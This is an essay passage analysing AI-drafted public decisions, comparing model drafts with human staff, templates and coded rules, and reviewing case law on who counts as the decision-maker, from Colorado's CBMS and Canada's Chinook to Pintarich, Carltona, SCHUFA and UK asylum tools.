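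A human drafter can also answer questions. A judge who wonders about a missing medical letter can ask the attorney whether she saw it and why she left it out. An approver could ask many AI tools the same thing, and the model might find the letter faster than the attorney would. But the model writes its explanation after the fact, and that explanation may not describe what caused the omission. Whoever wrote the draft, the approver also has to suspect that something is missing before she can ask about it.

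Corrections also affect later drafts differently. An attorney whose judge keeps restoring the same kind of evidence will probably start to include it, without anyone else's help. An approver who restores it in a model's draft has usually fixed only that case. But if she can reach the prompt writers, one new line in the prompt could fix every later draft in the agency, which no judge could do by correcting one attorney.

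In *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”*, Kuijper, who once ran the WTO's legal division, argues for strengthening the adjudicators who sign rulings instead of limiting their staff. He points out that permanent, anonymous staff also assist the highest courts in France and many other countries, where the judges are as able as their assistants and often more experienced. He would therefore pay WTO adjudicators properly and make the appeals posts full-time. The equivalent for AI-drafted decisions would be to give approvers more time and training, which would cancel some of the savings that led the agency to buy the tool.

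### Eight hundred attorneys or one model

Human drafters also differ from one another. Suppose that 800 of the Board's attorneys write drafts, since some do other work, such as quality review. Each has a lean, proposing somewhat more or fewer grants than a neutral drafter would. Suppose also that the leans average zero but are typically about 10 percentage points either way (a standard deviation of 10), that they are unrelated to one another, and that judges sign every draft.

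If each attorney handles the same number of cases, the lean of the whole office is the average of 800 individual leans. Generous and strict attorneys largely cancel out. The typical size of the average is one attorney's typical lean divided by the square root of the number of attorneys:

10 / √800 ≈ 10 / 28 ≈ 0.35 percentage points

In 100,000 cases, the office would make a net excess of about 350 grants or 350 refusals. If one model with a lean of 10 points wrote every draft, the excess would be 10,000. Rickman's experiment with care records gives a real example of a lean that does not cancel. Gemma tended to leave health details out of women's summaries across hundreds of people's records.

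The factor of 28 depends on the attorneys being independent, however, and they are not. They attend the same training and read the same manual. If the correlation between any two attorneys' leans is ρ, the typical lean of an office with N attorneys becomes

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 3.2 points, or 3,200 decisions in 100,000. The single model is then about three times worse than the attorneys instead of 28 times. A model with a lean of 2 points would be better than the attorneys. Hiring more attorneys would hardly help, because adding people doesn't cancel a lean they all share.

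The WTO's staff come closer to being a single drafter. According to a press report cited by Pauwelyn and Pelc, the director of the appeals staff read and revised the issues paper in every dispute. Kuijper says he constantly worried about consistency between panels when he ran the legal division, and he regards doing so as a duty. The important thing is how far the drafts lean the same way, whether a machine or a closely supervised office writes them.

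### When agencies share a model

Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement, the firms may hire worse employees overall when they all use it, because they lose the advantage of independent assessments. The result does not apply directly to welfare benefits, since councils don't compete for claimants. But public services rely on second opinions, and a reviewer who reads a summary from the same model the first official used has a less independent view of the file.

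In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself, but becomes a serious concern when the same algorithm, or different ones built on the same data, shuts a person out of many opportunities. If Mrs Hale's council, the office that pays her disability benefit and the body that hears her complaint all used a model that discounted relatives' accounts, her daughter's email might not help her with any of them.

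Buying from different developers may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions with four possible answers, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across developers. The study used test questions rather than case files, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

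If an agency uses one model to check another's drafts, the check will be weaker if both models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the first model leaves out a decisive fact in 5 per cent of 10,000 files, or 500. A checker whose errors are unrelated to the first model's might miss 5 per cent of those omissions and let 25 through. One that tends to overlook the same facts might miss half of them and let 250 through.

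### Whether varied drafters are fairer

Variety among the 800 attorneys also has a drawback, because their leans cancel out in the Board's totals but not in individual veterans' cases. If a neutral drafter would propose to grant a claim half the time, a generous attorney would do so 60 per cent of the time and a strict one 40 per cent, so the result depends partly on who gets the file. A single model would remove that difference, though its answers may still vary from one run to the next.

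Experts told the federal auditors that inconsistency between the Board's judges is a problem. Curda recommended that the Board work out how to study it, as the Social Security Administration has done. The Board disagreed, saying that judges must be independent and that some variation is proper. So nobody knows how much of a veteran's result is due to luck, or how much of that luck comes from the attorney rather than the judge.

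An unlucky draw may harm a veteran or Mrs Hale as much as a model's consistent mistake, because a veteran has only one Board and Mrs Hale has only one council. Creel and Hellman's argument makes such luck seem less serious than systematic exclusion, since a person whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can apply to another. In the example, the typical error in any one person's chances is 10 points whether it comes from a model or from an attorney picked at random, but with the model everyone's error runs in the same direction.

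An agency that looks for a repeated error should find it easier to correct in a model's drafts than in its staff's, because it can change one prompt instead of retraining 800 people. But an agency that uses a model may be less likely to look. When two attorneys interpret "cannot reliably wash and dress" differently, a judge who sees both drafts learns that the rule is unclear. If one model applies the same interpretation to every claimant, judges see no such disagreement in the drafts.

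## Templates, official guidance and rules written into software

Colleagues prepare only some of the text that officials sign. Mrs Hale's council would have had standard letters, a staff manual and case-handling software long before it bought an AI tool. All of these narrow an official's choices, but at different points in her work.

A template supplies the words of a decision. Suppose the council's standard refusal letter contains the sentence "You are able to wash and dress without assistance." The official can delete it, but refusing Mrs Hale for that reason takes one click, and giving any other reason means typing a paragraph. A manager or lawyer normally approves the template, though staff sometimes write their own and share them with colleagues.

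Guidance affects how the official reads the rule before she decides anything. If the manual defines "reliably" as five mornings out of seven, Mrs Hale's claim depends on whether she has two bad mornings a week or three. The official may depart from the manual if she can justify it. Senior staff approve guidance, and many agencies publish it.

A rule written into software gives officials less discretion than a template or official guidance does. If the software refuses anyone who can dress on five mornings, the official can change the outcome only by entering a different number of mornings. Managers approve the software's specification, but a programmer writes the code that applies the rule, and the managers may never read that code.

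### Colorado's benefits system

Colorado used a computer system, CBMS, to work out who should receive food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other benefits. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) used the system's release notes to show that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another denied it to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility". Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify. State auditors found at least one error in 72 per cent of the food stamp applications they sampled and 41 per cent of the Medicaid cases.

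Caseworkers reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, so Colorado formally had the safeguard that agencies now promise for AI drafts. The system still produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Some caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the faulty rules, but that helped only one claimant at a time. Programmers were responsible for correcting the rules, and they were slow. The Denver Post reported a cancer survivor's trouble with the system in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007.

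Citron argues that the programmers made new policy unintentionally and without the authority or expertise to do so. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes most of the wrong rules in benefits systems to mistakes or inattention. A coding mistake is hardly a policy at first. But Colorado's administrators could easily have known about the cancer rule once the press had reported it, and by leaving it in force for almost two more years, they made it the state's own policy.

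Designers could also exclude people without writing a rule. In 2005 the menu on Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but the website was the only way to do it, so staff had no application to approve. New York's food stamp software had a similar gap for some immigrants who had suffered domestic violence, until a federal judge ordered the city to fix it. A form that gives Mrs Hale's assessor only "Yes" and "No" is a milder case, because the assessor still knows about her.

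Citron also cites a legal-services worker in Massachusetts who said that IT specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. If so, the designers there influenced the written policy itself, before any programming error could alter it.

### Guidance that binds in practice

Before a US federal agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a proposal and invite public comment. It can issue guidance without doing this because guidance is supposed to leave people free to depart from it.

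In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court in Washington considered whether a guidance document from the Environmental Protection Agency was binding in practice. The document set out how state authorities should review the monitoring requirements in air-pollution permits, and its closing paragraph described it as guidance only. The judges gave that paragraph little weight. In their view, guidance binds in practice if headquarters treats it as controlling in the field, or leads state authorities to believe that the agency will reject permits that depart from it. They set the document aside because the agency had not consulted the public.

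This test looks at how people use a text, whatever its author calls it. An official who has to justify every departure to her manager may treat a manual as a rule, and she may treat a model draft the same way even if every page is marked "for assistance only". The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) extends the argument to software and lists the duty to consult the public as one ground on which disabled people could challenge benefit algorithms.

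However, guidance does not always change policy. *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) describes a Canadian entrepreneur visa case in which the court found that new written instructions to officers had not changed who was eligible. The court also rejected the claim of "mass refusal".

### Refusal reasons from a menu

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, used software that came closer to AI drafting because it supplied the reasons for a refusal in full sentences. A group of immigration officers and in-house technical staff built the tool, Chinook, in Microsoft Excel because the official case system was slow to load. In *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, Balakrishnan (2021) found from court documents that they first built it without legal oversight. Chinook shows many applications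 for study permits, work permits and visitor visas on one spreadsheet, with columns for details such as age and marital status.

When an officer decides to refuse an application, Chinook opens a notes generator. The officer picks from a multiple-choice list of reasons, and the software produces standard sentences that she can use, edit or ignore. Meurrens's *Chinook* quotes the pop-up message asking officers to "write an individual note" if the generated text does not reflect their reasons. IRCC had no procedure to ensure that managers later reviewed how officers had used the tool. Its *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) states that officers did not have to use Chinook at all.

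The officer chooses the outcome before she sees any text, which supports the view that she stays in charge, although she no longer writes the reasons herself.

Lawyers suspected that the tool also led to more refusals. According to court documents that Balakrishnan cites, IRCC refused 34 per cent of study permit applications in 2018, the year Chinook came into use, 40 per cent in 2019 and 53 per cent in 2020. Ready-made refusals make refusing quicker, but approvals probably need little explanation anyway, so the tool may only have removed an incentive to approve. The rise may also have other causes, since the pandemic disrupted 2020 and overseas study permit applications had more than tripled between 2011 and 2019. Because the tool was optional, the department could have compared officers who used it with officers who did not, but its witness could not confirm how many were using it.

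De Boer and Raaphorst distinguish the freedom that officials formally have from how they use it. Chinook left the formal freedom unchanged, so any effect would show only in what officers wrote. Two unrelated refusals that reached Canada's Federal Court, one of an entrepreneur and one of a student, contain the phrase "Weighing the factors in this application" followed by a full stop where a comma belongs, and the next sentence is also identical. The wording presumably came from a common source. The error is harmless, but it shows how easily prepared wording reaches the final record uncorrected. It doesn't show that the wording decided either case.

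### Whether the software had decided

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen who wanted to start a lift and escalator business in Canada, argued in *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) that an artificial intelligence tool, Chinook, had produced the refusal of his application. The Federal Court replied that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision, and that the court's task was to ask whether it was reasonable. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but thought this irrelevant, writing that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

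The facts made this an easy case for the government. The officer's criticisms of the business plan, from an engineer's low salary to the lack of warehouse space, were too detailed to look like text from a menu. Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked. The tool was a spreadsheet, though BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* reads the ruling as approval for AI-written decisions. IRCC's 2024 update of *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* denies that Chinook uses AI, but still cites the ruling in the department's favour. IRCC has consistently maintained that its officers decide, unlike the Australian tax office in *Pintarich*, which disowned a letter that its officer had produced from a template.

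Other applicants did better by challenging the reasons instead of the software. In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an engineer who wanted to take a business degree challenged the refusal of his application. Justice Grammond noted that the refusal consisted largely of boilerplate that judges saw repeatedly and that seemed to come from Chinook. He accepted the use of boilerplate as long as he could be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts. The officer had doubted the plan partly because the engineer already had a job and his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a pay rise. The judge called these reasons "devoid of logic" and quashed the refusal.

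A week or so later, in *Khosravi*, the same judge considered the case of a woman who planned to build a resort hotel on family land in Iran. The officer had answered her study plan with what the Federal Court called "three boilerplate sentences that frequently recur in similar decisions". Justice Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused this. He warned that a decision might well be unreasonable if such a tool gave the officer a "truncated vision" of the file.

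The student in the other refusal, Fatemah Mehrara, had run a production workshop in Iran and wanted to study management. In *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista dismissed as speculative her claim that Chinook had restricted the officer's discretion. He set the refusal aside anyway, because the officer had not explained the conclusion that her detailed plan made no sense.

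One of the officer's reasons was that Mehrara's ties to Iran would weaken if her son came with her. The judge, quoting an earlier ruling, observed that refusing a permit for this reason amounts to refusing everyone who brings a family member. If officers can select such a sentence from a list, whoever put it there has come close to writing a new condition for a permit, though an individual officer might see only a plausible remark about one family.

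These rulings can't show how often standard reasons went wrong, because they concern only people who could afford to go to court. Prehar also reports that many other challenges to Chinook were settled. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude that an applicant must connect the tool to a specific error. That is hard without records, and IRCC told officers to delete Chinook's spreadsheets daily. Justice Battista suggested that this "may not reflect best practice".

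### Standard text and model drafts compared

Officials relied on prepared text long before language models, as the opposing view holds, but that doesn't show they stayed in charge. In Colorado, they signed results they knew were wrong and could not properly correct. In Canada, they still chose the outcome but lost some control over the reasoning. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes discretion between the levels of an institution instead of simply reducing it. Templates and coded rules were already redistributing discretion in this way.

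Whether model drafts move more authority than the older texts did depends on how they differ.

| | Templates and guidance | Coded rules | Model drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone read the wording before use? | Yes | Yes, if they have access and can read code | No, only the prompt |
| Has someone with authority approved it? | Usually, though not always before use | The specification, but often not the code | Only the approver, one case at a time |
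| Can a claimant find and challenge it? | Often, through published guidance or repeated sentences | With difficulty, often only through a lawsuit | She can challenge the signed reasons, but may not know that a model wrote them |
| Does it fit itself to the case? | No | Only through the data that staff enter | Yes |

People are better protected when a rule can be read before it is applied. A lawyer who had seen Colorado's rule on cancer patients could have compared it with the statute before anyone was denied treatment. A language model contains no equivalent sentence to inspect. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all the eligibility rules, which leaves unclear who, if anyone, had checked them.

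Approval separates templates and coded rules from AI drafts less than it first appears to. Chinook's standard sentences began as officers' own work, and the managers who accepted Colorado's system evidently had not caught its errors. A model's draft at least goes to an official who can reject it, but nobody approves the pattern across thousands of drafts, such as a tendency to discount what relatives report.

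That pattern is also harder for claimants to find. Canadian lawyers became suspicious of Chinook because clients kept bringing them refusals with the same wording. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) announces that officers' decision notes now accompany refusal letters, which makes comparison easier. But if a model discounted relatives' accounts in fifty letters, it could word each refusal differently, and a lawyer would need to count outcomes across many files to find the pattern.

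The most important difference is that an AI draft can address the particular case, which has both benefits and drawbacks. A claimant is better off with reasons that address her evidence than with a stock sentence about somebody else's circumstances. If the draft misdescribes Mrs Hale's bad mornings, she can point to the mistake.

However, a poor fit also exposed careless decisions. In Mehrara's case, the Federal Court held that the presence or absence of analysis in the reasons is enough to show whether the decision-maker considered the evidence. This is a sensible inference when an official writes the analysis. But a language model could easily have written a fluent paragraph on why Mehrara's plan was unconvincing, citing her workshop, her engineering background and her management course. The officer could have signed it without opening the file, and the court might then have upheld the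 refusal even though the officer had considered no more evidence than before.

Judges could still catch a model's illogical reasoning, as in the engineer's case, but they would lose a fairly easy-to-spot sign that the official had not been paying attention.

### Publishing the prompt

Agencies could address much of this by treating prompts like guidance. A senior official would approve the standing instructions and the agency would publish them, so lawyers could challenge a line such as "List the needs that the evidence confirms" before it affected anyone. This would be a clear improvement on secret instructions like those behind the Home Office's asylum summaries. Agencies may object that publication helps people cheat, which is why IRCC withholds the keywords that Chinook uses to flag applications. That objection has some force for instructions about detecting fraud, but very little for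 an instruction about how to summarise a care file.

A published prompt does not determine the output, though. Suppose that under one model, the instruction to list confirmed needs produces drafts that mention a relative's account in 60 out of 100 borderline files, and the vendor then switches to a model that does so in 45. In 10,000 such files, 1,500 fewer drafts would mention what the family had reported, even though the published prompt had not changed. Rickman's care records provide a real example, in which two models summarised the same people differently. A change to the vendor's document search could have a similar effect.

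Agencies should publish their prompts, even though prompts don't fix decisions. Manuals never did either, since two caseworkers can read the same paragraph of guidance and reach opposite results, but publishing guidance is still useful. However, caseworkers' readings partly cancel out, like the leanings of the Board's attorneys, and rarely all change at once, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight.

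To get closer to the protection that published guidance offers, an agency would have to approve the prompt together with a named version of the model and the document search. It could run that combination many times on a fixed set of invented files, including some like Mrs Hale's, and publish how often each important fact and each proposed outcome appeared in the drafts. Changing any part would require a new run and a new approval. The agency could promise this only if its supplier had to give notice before changing the model.

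## Whom the law treats as the decision-maker

If Mrs Hale challenges a refusal in court, her council will almost certainly have to answer for it. A court can decide who is responsible for a decision without deciding who controlled it. Canadian judges did this in the Chinook cases, where they reviewed the officers' reasons but mostly did not examine the software. The law is less settled when the official sent a text without reading it, or knew the evidence only from someone else's account.

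### A letter its sender had not read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official named Celantano discussed payment with both men, then keyed some details into one of hundreds of computer templates, and the system produced and sent a letter. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later decided that he still owed nearly all the remaining interest, about $318,000.

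Celantano testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the power to waive so much.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia who heard the appeal thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two ruled against him. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that Celantano had never reached a conclusion. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

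Justice Kerr disagreed. Celantano had the power to waive the interest, was dealing with Pintarich's request and meant to send him a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. Such an official has made a decision, though not the one he intended. Kerr thought it would cause confusion if agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what an official had privately thought. He also doubted such cases would remain rare, since agencies were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

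Pintarich lost his appeal and had to pay the tax office's costs. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal. A senior tax official later told senators that the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

The majority's rule could help either side when a model drafts the decision. If an official signed Mrs Hale's refusal letter without reading it, she could argue that the council had not yet decided her claim. If the unread letter granted her daily help, the council could make the same argument and withdraw the help. In practice the rule probably favours agencies, because an agency can ask its staff what they read and thought, and a claimant usually can't.

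Most approvers also differ from Celantano. An official who glances at a proposed refusal and signs it has presumably concluded that the claim should fail, even if she gave it very little thought. The majority did not say how much thought is enough.

The court ruled that the sentence about interest did not bind the tax office. None of the judges needed to find out who had written it, and the ruling left that question open, although the writer had determined what the letter promised.

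### Relying on what other people have read

Since the 1930s, American courts have dealt with officials who sign decisions after other people have read the evidence. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum charges for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had not heard the evidence himself. The case, *Morgan v. United States*, reached the Supreme Court several times.

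In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to take, sift and analyse the evidence as long as the person who decided then considered it. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture whose order was being challenged, later testified that he had dipped into the record, which ran to thousands of pages, read the written arguments and consulted his staff. In 1938 the justices assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and declined to probe his mental processes. In 1941 they added that he should never have been questioned about them. Later case law allows such questions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

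An American claimant who suspects that an official signed an AI draft unread will therefore struggle to prove it. The *Pintarich* majority made the outcome depend on what the official was thinking, but the *Morgan* cases make it hard to question officials about their thinking.

The livestock agents nevertheless won in 1938, because the officials who had argued the government's case against them had also prepared the findings Wallace adopted, and the agents had no chance to see those findings and reply. That ruling may be more useful to claimants than the rule about hearing. An AI draft can likewise contain points against a claimant who never sees them, although a model is not a prosecutor and a benefits office does not hold the kind of formal hearing the agents were entitled to. The summary Wallace read also came from the agents' own written arguments, so they could make sure it included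 their best evidence.

Courts that will not ask what an official was thinking depend heavily on the written reasons. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) consider a benefits office that scores claims by computer and then has a language model write the justification. They object that the model would produce a plausible imitation of past explanations without identifying the actual grounds for the decision. They also describe language models as incapable of applying law to facts, which is less convincing now than it was in 2024. Their objection does not depend on that claim, because a model could write excellent reasons for refusing Mrs Hale that had nothing to do with why her score was low.

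In Britain the leading case is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a food factory during the war, and the company complained that the minister had not considered the matter personally. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to perform them all themselves, so responsible officials act for them, and in law an official's decision is the minister's own. The *Carltona* principle openly separates answering for a decision from controlling it, because the minister answers to Parliament for a decision he may never have heard of.

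Parliament can require a minister to consider a matter personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. It held that the law had required the Secretary of State to consider Adams's detention personally, but a junior minister had signed the order.

*Carltona* concerns officials, and a language model is not an official. Parliament has passed specific laws when it wanted computers to make decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The department is then responsible for those decisions, although the people who program the computer largely determine them.

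An official who signs a draft written by a model probably needs no such law, because a court can treat her as the responsible official and the draft as preparatory work. But *Carltona* is based on the assumption that someone responsible has actually considered the case, and possibly nobody has if the minister relies on the official and the official relies on the draft.

### Arbitrators and their assistants

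Arbitrators have less freedom to delegate than ministers, since the parties usually choose each arbitrator for his or her own judgement. In 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Their assistant, the lawyer Martin Valasek, had billed about 3,000 hours, more than any of the arbitrators. Russia argued in the Dutch courts that he had written much of the awards, and its expert supported the claim with stylometry, the method that Pauwelyn and Pelc applied to WTO rulings.

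The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2020. The court held that even if Valasek had drafted large parts of the text, that did not show that the arbitrators had left the decisions to him, and that they had taken responsibility for what they signed. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld this part of the ruling in 2021, and Russia's last appeal failed in October 2025. The courts could accept the awards as the arbitrators' own without determining how much Valasek's drafts had shaped their thinking.

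In 2025, John LaPaglia brought a similar complaint about AI to a federal court in California, in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. He had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. He alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write the award and had thereby handed over a job the parties had given to him alone. LaPaglia said that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for another piece of writing, and that the award cited facts nobody had presented. His lawyers also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written, but its answer to such a question is very poor evidence.

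Under the Dutch courts' reasoning, LaPaglia would have to prove both that ChatGPT wrote the award and that the arbitrator adopted its conclusions without judging the case himself. Facts in the award that came from outside the record are better evidence of the second point than its writing style, although people also include such facts by mistake.

### When preparing a decision counts as making it

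European data protection law offers a way to look beyond the person who formally signs a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions covered by Article 22, because its customers decide whether to lend.

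In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as the decision-maker, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would not have the information to explain it.

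Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* points out that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) questions whether a score is a decision, and notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores.

Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to a public body. The national employment service had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it determined a jobseeker's group, even though an adviser made the final decision, and sent the case back to a lower court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice added that a person in OQ's position is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure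 and principles actually used on her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

The reasoning could plausibly apply to a draft that proposes refusing Mrs Hale. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning. They treated the score as solely automated because it was profiling, which covers any automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health. A draft that describes Mrs Hale as able to wash and dress evaluates her health, and losing daily help would certainly affect her significantly.

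It is hard to tell whether the official draws strongly on the draft. The German court inferred this from how often banks refuse people with low scores. But a careful official and a careless one can both sign 98 per cent of drafts, so an approval rate is much weaker evidence than the banks' refusals. A bank cannot recalculate SCHUFA's score, whereas the official has Mrs Hale's file and can form her own view. A judge would also need evidence of how often officials read the files or reversed bad drafts.

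Courts seem more likely to extend the SCHUFA ruling to proposed decisions than to neutral summaries, because a summary proposes no outcome for the official to follow. But the concern about a gap in protection also applies to summaries with some force. If the summary left out the daughter's email, Mrs Hale could ask the council why, and the council might not know.

Even a broad reading might not make the system designers answerable. SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business, whereas a vendor that runs a drafting tool on a council's instructions would usually process data on the council's behalf. The council would then answer for the draft as well as the signed letter. The model developer may never see the file. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, discusses Uber, which built its own system and still owed people meaningful human involvement. He notes that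 Article 22 does not follow the division between developers and deployers, unlike the EU AI Act, which gives suppliers duties of their own. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

### What counts as meaningful involvement in Britain

The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, which now apply a different text. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The rules generally allow significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the people affected about them and lets those people comment, contest the result and have a person intervene.

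The older prohibition largely survives for sensitive data, which includes health, religious beliefs and political opinions, according to the law firm Freshfields. Mrs Hale's file is mostly about her health, and many asylum claims concern religion or politics. If the official's involvement in such a case is not meaningful, the agency needs a specific legal basis for the decision, so it matters a lot how courts interpret "meaningful".

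The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Its section *What is ADM* (2026) explains that the rules usually do not cover using AI to summarise a meeting, because the summary is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone. They do cover a hospital that ranks incoming patients by an algorithm's estimate of risk, without meaningful human involvement. A summary of a care file falls somewhere between these cases.

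The ICO also warns that an organisation may look for human involvement at the wrong point if it misidentifies the decision. In Mrs Hale's case, an official took part if the important decision was the signed refusal, but no one at the council did if it was the choice to leave out her daughter's email.

Lawyers describe the required involvement in similar terms. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says a person must be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, calls for review that is timely, competent and "more than a token gesture".

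These requirements can lead to different conclusions about the same official. The careless approver in the earlier example formed her own view in 200 of 1,000 cases and signed the other 800 drafts without one. Because she had the authority to change every draft, all 1,000 would count as human decisions under a test of authority alone, but the 800 might not under a test of active involvement. The rules apply to each decision separately, but the signatures look identical, so the council could tell Mrs Hale which group her case was in only if it had recorded how the official reviewed her file.

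The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO had not yet published its final guidance in mid-November 2026, according to its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Ministers can declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such a regulation could settle how the law classifies a decision without changing how much anyone reads before approving it.

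### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

In March 2026, shortly before the Home Office launched its summary tool, three barristers published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the department's use of AI in asylum cases. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, commissioned the opinion. The Home Office had stated that its tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". The barristers agree that the tools legally cannot do this, but seriously doubt the claim that they do not do it in practice, because hurried caseworkers may rely on the summaries instead of the evidence.

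They write in a footnote that, on what was then known, asylum caseworkers do not appear to be delegating their decisions or giving up their independent judgement. They also do not consider the use of AI unlawful in itself. They mainly argue that the caseworker must personally consider all the relevant evidence, and that it isn't enough for the tool to have processed it. There is no problem if she reads the whole interview, but if she relies on a summary that left out a relevant fact, her decision may be unlawful even though she plainly made it herself.

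This argument bears more directly on the question of control than the rulings on signatures do, but it is hard to use because a claimant would have to know what the summary omitted and whether the caseworker had noticed the omission in the transcript. The barristers therefore want an audit trail that shows whether she opened the original evidence. This would be useful, although it wouldn't show whether she had read the transcript.

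They are firmer about secrecy, arguing in a passage quoted in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the summaries. They think the failure to tell claimants is "likely to be unlawful". The livestock agents won in 1938 on a similar point. A claimant who could see the summary could compare it with her own interview and point out a missing arrest before anyone decided her claim, so she would not need to prove what the caseworker was thinking.

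In reply to an information request, the Home Office said it does not tell claimants about the summary because it is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript. That is a good reason if caseworkers always read the transcript carefully, but whether they do is disputed. The borders inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning the next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

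The barristers also suggest that, instead of writing a summary, the tool could produce an index showing the caseworker, for example, which paragraphs of the interview mention torture. She would then read the claimant's own words, with no ready-made account to adopt. The designers would still influence what she noticed, because they would choose the labels, and she might read passages without one less closely.

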